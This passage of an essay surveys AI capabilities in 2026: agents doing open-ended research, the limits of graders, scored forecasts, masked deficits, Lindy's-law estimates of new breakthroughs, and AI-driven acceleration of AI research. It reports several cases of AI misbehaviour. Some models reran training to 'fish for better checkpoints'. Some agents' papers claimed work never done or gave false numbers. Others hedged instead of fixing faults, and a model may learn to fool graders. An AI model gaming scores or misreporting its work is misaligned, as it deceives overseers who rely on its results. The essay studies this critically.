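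This is good evidence that explicit rules help, but a language model can write the rules itself. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry in which copies of an open language model wrote and tested small programs for each puzzle. It scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on that for ARC-AGI-3. In the games, the agents kept files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses, and nothing that happened in a game changed their weights.

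### Research with no answer key

Models do much worse when they have to decide what would count as a good answer. Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished AI research papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful chips. An author of each original paper then graded the result as a conference reviewer would. The two results scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

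The agents did all the engineering themselves and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas were much like those the human authors had started with. But they then dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests, and one settled on an approach after five hours although it had planned to explore for 42. When automatic reviewers found serious faults, the agents added caveats instead of changing course. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

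There are only two papers here. The graders knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had answered the questions differently themselves. The human authors had spent months on the work, so a team of people with six days might have struggled too. But the graders complained about basic faults. One agent tried a few signals, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal existed. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, produced nearly all the same failures.

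*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) describes a larger test, in which scientists at US national laboratories proposed follow-ups to existing papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work that nobody had done or gave numbers that contradicted the records.

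*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether models could invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after an adjustment for slower training. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved none. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until they got a better score by chance, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models that seemed to have memorised the researchers' paper did better but still didn't match the human method, so a lack of ideas can't be the only problem.

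### A growing chasm?

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones. There is plainly a gap, with the Riemann hypothesis on one side and those rejected papers on the other.

It is harder to say whether the gap is growing. Models have clearly improved at verifiable tasks, but researchers would also need to measure open-ended work repeatedly in the same way, and the trial with two papers is only a starting point. The scoring could also hide progress. If a paper must meet every condition, a model that goes from meeting a third of them to meeting most of them still scores zero. Strict scoring hid steady progress in arithmetic in the same way. Owen and Bye think that recent models score far better on their task than models from a year earlier would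 have.

Models also fail at some tasks whose results are easy to check, so the dividing line is less clean than the word "chasm" suggests. Owen and Bye's task had a numerical measure of success, and the models still did badly. Software is easy to test, yet *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI figures in which agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving the systems that run OpenAI's models. They completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. Both agents in the trial with unpublished papers exceeded a nine-page limit, which any program could have checked. The lack of a checker can't explain these failures. Long projects also require planning and managing time, and the agents were bad at both.

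Ng explains the unevenness differently. He thinks progress became piecemeal after developers had used up most of the open web. To make a model good at a particular programming language or a niche in medicine, a company collects and cleans data on that subject. For skills such as using a web browser, it builds the kind of practice environments that Patel describes. This is hard work, but Ng expects it to keep producing rapid progress, so his explanation does not imply a fundamental barrier.

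Frieder's experience fits that description. His high scores came from many separate choices about the model, its memory and the way agents checked each other's work, and he concludes that no single component was responsible. The results on open mathematical problems fit less well, since nobody could have prepared examples for hundreds of them in advance. But practice on other proofs could have taught general mathematical skill. The results would then be evidence of wide generalisation within mathematics, but little evidence about anything else. Williams raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest mathematical problems but "struggle to plan a wedding". One test would be to train a model further on proofs alone and see whether its essays and plans also improved. A large improvement would count against Ng's account.

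### Would better graders solve it?

Many people expect the gap to close once developers have a good way to grade open-ended work. Reinforcement learning requires a score for each attempt, which Lean provides for proofs and test suites provide for programs. If developers could score essays and research papers as reliably, models could practise on those too.

Kirgis and colleagues found some support for this. The AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The researchers suggest that a reliable grader could lead to quick progress. But a grader that rejected everything would have looked equally good, because both papers deserved rejection. One outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, was much more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also concludes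 that this tool "cannot be trusted in isolation".

A grader has to be very accurate when good work is rare. Suppose a model writes 1,000 drafts, of which ten are excellent, and the grader approves 90% of the excellent ones and 5% of the rest. It will approve nine excellent drafts and about 50 others, so training on the approved drafts will mostly reward ordinary work. The model may then learn to get more drafts approved without writing better ones. Lean doesn't accept invalid proofs, so one success in a million attempts is still worth learning from. Repeated training runs in Owen and Bye's test show that models will exploit chance even when the score is a plain number.

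Graders can still be useful without covering everything. Welleck's integrity check compared each paper's claims with records of what the agent had done, and most papers failed. Training could penalise such false claims without agreement about what makes research interesting.

### Why writing is a hard case

A program can check a text's spelling and length, and sometimes its facts, but it can't easily tell whether an explanation suits the person who asked for it or whether a letter of condolence is tactful. Persuasive writing is one of the few kinds with a measurable outcome, such as whether people changed their minds, and AI beat human experts in the persuasion experiments described earlier.

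People aren't reliable graders either. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two committees at a major AI conference reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Some of that disagreement comes from carelessness, but much of it comes from differences in taste. A model that learned to satisfy the average reviewer might write inoffensive prose that nobody wants to read. The stories in the earlier comparison may be an example, since they were much more predictable than human ones.

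Ng's own example of a failure is that models struggle to write in certain styles that many editors could manage. The agents' research papers were hard to follow, which is a more basic fault. One expert called the writing "dense and heavily hedged", and the other couldn't tell what mattered, even after the organisers asked for a more readable version.

This can't be a barrier in principle for machines in general unless people can do something that no machine can, and none of the evidence here shows that. For short pieces, it may not be much of a barrier. If training needs a million judgements and a person can judge a letter in a minute, the grading takes about 17,000 hours, or a year's work for eight people. If judging a research paper properly takes two days, a million judgements take 8,000 years of work. So with human graders, long and original writing faces a barrier of cost. Removing it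 would take a cheap grader that models can't fool. Training a bigger model on the same checkable tasks wouldn't necessarily produce one, so the barrier is most likely one of method. That conclusion would be wrong if successive models scored steadily better on questions from unpublished papers without any new kind of grading.

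## Could there be a barrier that nobody has named?

Philosophy Bear suspected in 2022 that there might be barriers nobody had named, and asked readers to report any large category of written task that a language model couldn't attempt. Four years later, we can check what the original judgement missed.

### What the 2022 list left out

The essay named continual learning as the only obvious gap. Three other deficits soon became prominent. Models were bad at extended reasoning, lost track of what they were doing in long independent work, and made mistakes too often to be left unsupervised.

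Extended reasoning improved mainly because developers began in 2024 to use reinforcement learning to train models to write out a chain of thought before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared these reasoning models with earlier ones on four measures of ability. On three, reasoning models brought a one-off jump, followed by progress two to three times as fast as before. The fourth, based on machine-learning puzzles where a model gets five attempts at working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of earlier data. Written reasoning, more reinforcement learning and more computing at the time of use all arrived within a few months, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed, but none of these changes was simply making a 2022 model bigger.

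The usual measure of how well models handle long independent work is the 50% time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that a model is predicted to complete half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the measure, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, puts the doubling time for recent models at about three and a half months. The trend is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less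 than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Time horizons were growing for years before reasoning models existed, so scale probably caused much of the early growth. The introduction of reasoning models seems to explain the faster growth since 2024 better than scale does.

Longer horizons and better reliability are closely related. METR's researchers attribute the longer horizons mainly to models being more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, with help from better reasoning and tool use. If a model fails at a constant rate per minute, halving that rate doubles its horizon. But a model with a long horizon can still be quite unreliable. Under the same assumption, one that completes 110-minute tasks half the time would reach 80% success only on tasks of up to 35 minutes, and 99% only on tasks of up to about a minute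 and a half. Reliability has therefore improved a great deal, through scale as well as new methods, but it is the least solved of the three.

This complaint described a real gap, because people can work on one problem for a week and the models of 2022 couldn't. It therefore wasn't just another case of moving the bar for intelligence, as an optimist could object. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* gives chess as an example of the bar moving, since chess mattered much less to discussions of intelligence after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

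Commenters on Philosophy Bear's essay had also identified two of the three deficits and a remedy for one of them. One named agency as the biggest missing piece. Another pointed out that a model could write "internal monologues" into its context window to work through complicated arguments, which would get round any limit on what it can do in a single prediction.

### Scoring the forecasts

Both sides have made many predictions since 2022, and selective quotation can make either look foolish. A fairer approach is to score a prediction from either side as right or wrong only if it specified something observable and an event or deadline has since settled it. This leaves vaguer predictions unscored, even sensible ones.

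In June 2022 the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson debated whether bigger models would overcome GPT-3's failures. Pinker doubted that each new model would avoid the blunders critics had found in the last one, because he thought enormous training sets could at best compensate for the lack of a world model. He also thought nobody used GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs because it was built to extend text, whereas people use language to express and perceive intentions. People now use language models for both tasks, but developers first had to train the models to follow instructions. Pinker may therefore have identified a real limitation of GPT-3 but overestimated how hard it would be to fix.

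In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson (2022) replied that the engineering question would soon become much clearer. He expected people to find out by the end of the decade whether large models could represent the outside world, reject absurd premises, avoid contradicting themselves, or even produce original proofs and scientific hypotheses, but he didn't predict that they would succeed. The question about proofs was answered four years early.

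Neither Pinker nor Aaronson had predicted the progress that language models had already made. Pinker admitted that large networks had proved his intuitions wrong. Aaronson wrote in a comment, reproduced in New Savanna's *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022), that he had "utterly failed to predict the deep learning revolution". He used to think that computing power would be useless without a research effort that might take centuries or millennia.

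The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in 2022 that language models would hit a wall. In November 2024, according to New Savanna, he considered himself vindicated. The prediction is hard to score because "a wall" could mean several things. Marcus was wrong if he meant that language models would stop improving, but the shift to reasoning models is some evidence for him if he meant that just making the models of 2022 larger would bring diminishing returns.

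*A Bear Case* made more specific predictions in early 2025. It predicted that reports of models innovating by themselves would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked, and that reinforcement learning would not generalise meaningfully beyond tasks that are easy to verify. It also said in advance that if mathematics were solved, the other predictions might be invalid. When a reader asked what else would change the author's mind, another complained that passing the tests he offered would nearly amount to AGI. Someone else defended the tests but accepted that people might therefore not see AGI coming until the last moment.

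Forecasters who expect rapid progress have also been wrong. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of fast AI development, forecast how long a task models could complete. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared these forecasts with internal OpenAI and Google data on real work. At an 80% success rate, the scenario's task lengths were 111 times OpenAI's figure and 114 times Google's. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times too long. Some of the gap exists because messy company work differs from test tasks, but the scenario was supposed to describe real work.

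| Forecaster | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pinker, 2022 | Bigger models will probably go on making blunders | No score, as it names no particular blunder or date |
| Aaronson, 2022 | By 2030 people will know whether models can produce original proofs | Right |
| Marcus, 2022 | Language models will hit a wall | No score, as it names no measure |
| *A Bear Case*, 2025 | Reports of models innovating by themselves will prove misleading | Wrong in mathematics, unless human guidance counts against every result |
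| *A Bear Case*, 2025 | Reinforcement learning won't generalise far beyond easily checked tasks | No score yet, but consistent with the evidence |
| *AI 2027* | Task lengths for late 2026 | Far too long for real work |
| Sholto Douglas | Continual learning will be solved satisfactorily in 2026 | Almost certainly wrong |
| Terence Tao, 2026 | An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050 | Wrong by 24 years, since Levent Alpöge released the proof he found with Claude in November 2026 |

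These are too few predictions to show which side forecasts better, and the vaguest ones couldn't have been proved wrong. But people who expected slow progress tended to underestimate progress on problems whose answers a computer can check, while people who expected fast progress tended to be too optimistic about how soon models would handle ordinary, messy work. Both mistakes are what you'd expect if models lack something that checkable tasks don't require.

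### Lists of what is missing

Philosophy Bear's list of missing abilities had one item. Pinker's longer 2022 list included a world model, a grasp of speakers' intentions, and the ability to learn from the amount of speech a child hears. *A Bear Case* emphasised agency, meaning the ability to stay on target after a task has become much more complicated than anything the model has memorised, and the ability to recognise which of its own ideas are good. Other sceptics list six unsolved problems: planning tasks within tasks, continual learning, learning from video, learning from few examples, generalisation, and reliability. Some think only one piece is missing, a learning algorithm like that of the human cortex, and that the rest will follow once somebody finds it.

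The lists disagree partly because they give different explanations of the same failures. An agent might work well on a large program for two days and then begin to undo its own changes. One sceptic would say it had forgotten why it made them, another that it couldn't plan, a third that it lacked agency, and a fourth that small errors had accumulated. Adding up the items on all the lists would count this failure four times. A newly discovered barrier may also turn out to be one that somebody had already described in other words.

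The explanations predict different things, so researchers can test them. If the agent forgot its reasons, a complete record of them in its context should stop the damage. If errors accumulated, a checker at each step should help whether or not the agent has a record. If it couldn't plan, it should do better when somebody else supplies the plan. If the agent still fails with all three, researchers would have good reason to look for a new explanation.

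Pinker and Aaronson's disagreement about intelligence matters here too. Pinker regards intelligence as a collection of mechanisms, each suited to particular goals and surroundings. If he's right, a model could have most of them and lack several that nobody has thought to test. Aaronson admits he can't define general intelligence, but he thinks the idea is coherent because a machine that thought like Einstein, only a thousand times faster, would plainly have a lot of it. If one broad ability accounts for most of what people do, a model that has it should have few unrelated gaps. Current models' uneven abilities fit Pinker's view better, although those abilities are broader than many people who shared his view expected.

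Every deficit that became prominent after 2022 appears on at least one of these lists. This offers only limited reassurance, because an item like "generalisation" or "reliability" covers almost any failure a researcher could discover. A list with such broad items can be complete without helping researchers find the next problem.

### How one deficit can mask another

A serious fault can go unnoticed because a worse one usually makes the model fail first. Suppose a model attempts 100 long jobs and its poor memory ruins 80 of them. A second fault, perhaps bad judgement about when to stop, ruins half of the remaining 20, so only 10 jobs succeed.

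Somebody who studied the 90 failures would blame memory for 80 and the second fault for 10. Fixing only the second fault would raise the success rate from 10% to 20%, so it would seem a minor problem. Fixing only memory would raise the success rate to 50%, and the second fault's share of the failures would rise from a ninth to all of them, even though the fault had not become worse.

Something like this may have happened with research. While agents could barely run an experiment without help, nobody could tell whether they would choose good ones. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could do the engineering, which exposed their poor judgement. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). In one task, models had to design new ways of evaluating AI.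 METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

It is also possible to make the opposite mistake and count one fault as two. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-5.6 Sol seemed unable to cope with new situations until software let it keep its earlier reasoning. Its apparent difficulty with new situations was only a consequence of losing that reasoning. In the example of the 100 jobs, if half the cases of bad judgement happened because the model forgot its goal, perfect memory would raise success to 75%.

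Self-contained tasks let researchers look for other faults without first solving the memory problem. If the second fault also occurs in short tasks, the model should succeed at about half of them, and researchers can find the fault now. One good candidate is a new METR task in which models scored philosophical arguments short enough to read in one go, and did worse than people. Newsroom America doesn't describe who the people were or how METR decided which scores were right. But if the result holds up, the models failed at reading and judging text, and better memory wouldn't fix that.

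Short, self-contained tasks can miss faults that would almost certainly appear in longer work. Suppose a fault leads a model badly astray about once in 200 hours of work. It would appear in about one of every 200 one-hour tests, and a tester would probably dismiss it as bad luck. Over a working year of 2,000 hours, the model would have about a one in 22,000 chance of avoiding it.

Other faults might appear only in long tasks. A system that learns for a year has to decide which old conclusions to give up, and to keep its purposes steady while almost everything else it has learned changes. It may also have to stay consistent with thousands of things it has told the same person. People manage this imperfectly, but well enough to keep a job or a friendship. No language model has learned continually for a year, so nobody knows how well one would do, and any fault of this kind can't be observed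 until the memory problem is largely solved.

Researchers could still get some early warning by simulating good memory, with a person keeping an agent's notes for several months and giving it exactly the right ones at the start of each task. Asawa and colleagues' continual-learning tests are a small version of this. Even systems with the full history in their context missed most of the possible gain, so something besides storage was limiting them. The tests don't show whether that was poor attention to long contexts or a deeper failure to learn from experience.

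### Can anyone estimate what is still unseen?

The Good–Turing estimate might help here. It estimates how much a sample has missed from the share of observations that are the only one of their kind, such as a birdwatcher's single sighting of a species.

Here is how it would work for language models, with invented numbers. A tester collects 200 failures and sorts them by kind:

- 90 in which the model forgot something from earlier
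- 50 invented facts
- 30 mistakes in calculation
- 22 ignored instructions
- 8 failures unlike each other or anything else

The last group makes up 8/200 of the total, so the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is about 4%. We can't infer from this how many new kinds there are or how serious they are. The 4% could consist of a single kind of failure or a thousand rare ones, and even the rarest could be serious enough to stop anyone from using the model.

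Real failures don't fit the method well, because it assumes random draws from a situation that stays the same. Testers go looking for faults they already suspect, and developers replace models every few months. The estimate also depends on how the tester sorts the failures, since language model mistakes have no agreed list of kinds like the one birdwatchers have for species. If she separates invented dates, titles and quotations, she will probably find more kinds that occur only once, and the estimate will rise. If she puts the eight odd ones into a single group called "other", it falls to zero.

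The estimate is even less reliable when one kind of failure masks others. Suppose developers fix forgetting. The 90 memory failures disappear, and the eight odd ones become about 7% of the remaining 110. But jobs that used to end in forgetting will now run longer, and some will fail in ways the tester never had a chance to observe. The original 4% applied to the old model's next failure on the same kind of task. The claim that continual learning is the last barrier concerns a different model doing longer work, so this method can't supply a number for it.

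Recording one-off failures is still useful. If testers sort every new model's failures in the same way, a growing share of one-off failures would suggest that improvements are exposing new problems. A falling share would suggest that the known lists cover most of what goes wrong, at least for tasks of that length.

### How long would people wait for a new method?

If some unnamed barrier does require a different method, it matters how soon somebody might find that method. Scott Alexander estimated this in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026. He argues that even if AGI needs a "new paradigm", it isn't necessarily far away, in reply to people who think the need for one means it must be.

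He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. Let T be the number of years since the last breakthrough. Then the chance of waiting more than another t years for the next is

P(wait > t) = T/(T + t)

This follows from assuming that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between two breakthroughs. If T years have passed since the last one, we will wait more than t years for the next only if those T years make up less than T/(T + t) of the gap, and the chance of that is T/(T + t). The transformer dates from 2017, nine years before Alexander wrote, so the chance that the next breakthrough of that size takes more than nine years is 9/18, or 50%. The chance that it takes more than three years is 9/12, or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance of a breakthrough within three years (the lower quartile).

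Alexander does the same for modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, and gets a median of 16 years and a lower quartile of about five. He points out that people who expect language models alone to reach AGI think it will take about three to five years.

The rule also gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for something like the transformer, and a 25% chance of waiting more than 48 years for something like deep learning, which fits his argument less well. Alexander regards Lindy's law as an upper bound, because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast and AI systems can increasingly help them. That may be a good reason to expect a shorter wait than the rule alone implies.

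The starting date makes a large difference. These are the results, in years from 2026, for the landmarks on Alexander's own list from 1967 onwards:

| Last comparable breakthrough | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, 2024 | 8 months | 2 | 6 |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback, 2022 | 1.3 | 4 | 12 |
| Transformer, 2017 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
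| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 5.3 | 16 | 48 |
| Multi-layer networks, 1967 | 20 | 59 | 177 |

Choosing a row means deciding how big a change is needed, which is what people disagree about. Alexander reports that Yann LeCun thinks AGI could come from within deep learning but not from language models, while Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else. Alexander thinks neural networks will be enough, since the brain is one. *A Bear Case*, which doesn't use this rule, guesses 5 to 15 years, based on the view that few major insights remain.

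For a barrier that already has a name, we could also measure T from when researchers first recognised the problem. They have known about catastrophic forgetting for more than 35 years. With T = 35, the median wait for a solution is another 35 years and the lower quartile is about 12. This is probably too pessimistic, since far more people work on forgetting now than in 1990 and their methods have improved. But this use of the rule is as legitimate as Alexander's, and for continual learning it answers a more specific question.

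The rule rests on one unfinished gap, and its forecasts could be far off when applied to the completed ones. In 1968, a year after multi-layer networks, it would have given even odds of another breakthrough within a year, but deep learning took another 42 years. In 2009 it would have given a median wait of 42 years, and deep learning arrived the next year. These misses don't refute the rule, because it is meant to be right on average over randomly chosen moments, but they show how little we can learn from it about any one moment.

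Alexander's argument also depends on the next breakthrough removing the right barrier. Chain of thought greatly increased what a model could compute, but did not make its learning permanent. If two separate breakthroughs as big as the transformer were necessary, and people searched for both at once, the chance of finding both would be 25% within nine years and about 6% within three, assuming the searches were independent. But one discovery might well speed up the other.

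Making a breakthrough work at full scale can take years. It took five to get from the transformer to ChatGPT. Alexander replies that most of that time went on scaling up, and that the companies now have the chips to do this, so they could scale up a new method quickly. He also expects that if scaling stops working, they will try the proposals they already have, and progress will then resume where it left off.

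This argument is plausible for a barrier that everyone can see, but weaker for one that nobody has named, because a company has to notice a problem before it starts looking for a solution. A model's loss could keep falling and its test scores keep rising while a masked fault stayed as bad as before. The company would have no reason to abandon a method that seemed to be working, and Alexander himself says that companies won't risk new paradigms while the old one still improves with scale.

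### Is AI making the wait shorter?

Past gaps between breakthroughs are a poor guide to future ones if AI has started to speed up the research. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 investigating this, and concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress was 1.9 times as fast on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from other developers reduced this to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

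Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Still, the result surprised people who follow the field closely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz also says the pace is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, the scenario whose task lengths were far above what OpenAI and Google report.

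Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, guesses that doubling the overall pace of progress would take about ten times as much research labour. Models improve through better methods as well as more computing, so methods would have to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing to test their ideas. If labour and computing matter about equally, labour would have to grow by roughly the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Cotra's guess is higher because ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12. If the acceleration feeds on itself, Cotra writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

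Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company with faster researchers would also give them more computing for experiments. He uses a formula in which progress in methods is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. If both inputs double, progress doubles, and a little under half of the improvement comes from the extra computing. He estimates that accounting for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. The acceleration would then depend more on how fast companies can add chips.

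In 2022 Pinker argued that "speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold", because experiments take time and only a tiny fraction of possible theories are worth testing. Cotra's calculation that ten times the labour only doubles progress is a milder version of the same point. Aaronson answered Pinker's second reason by arguing that a fast copy of Einstein would be as good as Einstein at finding the theories worth testing. Current models haven't shown that skill.

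This matters most for a barrier of method. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and companies can make a lot of that progress by refining a recipe that already works. To find a new method, somebody has to decide which unproven idea deserves months of work, and agents did badly at this in Kirgis and colleagues' trial. Suppose half of the search is spent choosing ideas and half testing them, and AI makes only the testing ten times faster. The whole search then takes 55% as long, and Alexander's median of nine years becomes about five. Making the testing a thousand times faster would save only about five more months.

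However, Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Cheap experiments can also make good judgement less necessary, because a company can test ideas that a careful researcher would have rejected. Models' ability to invent methods themselves may be a better guide to how long a barrier of method would last, and they did this badly in Owen and Bye's test.
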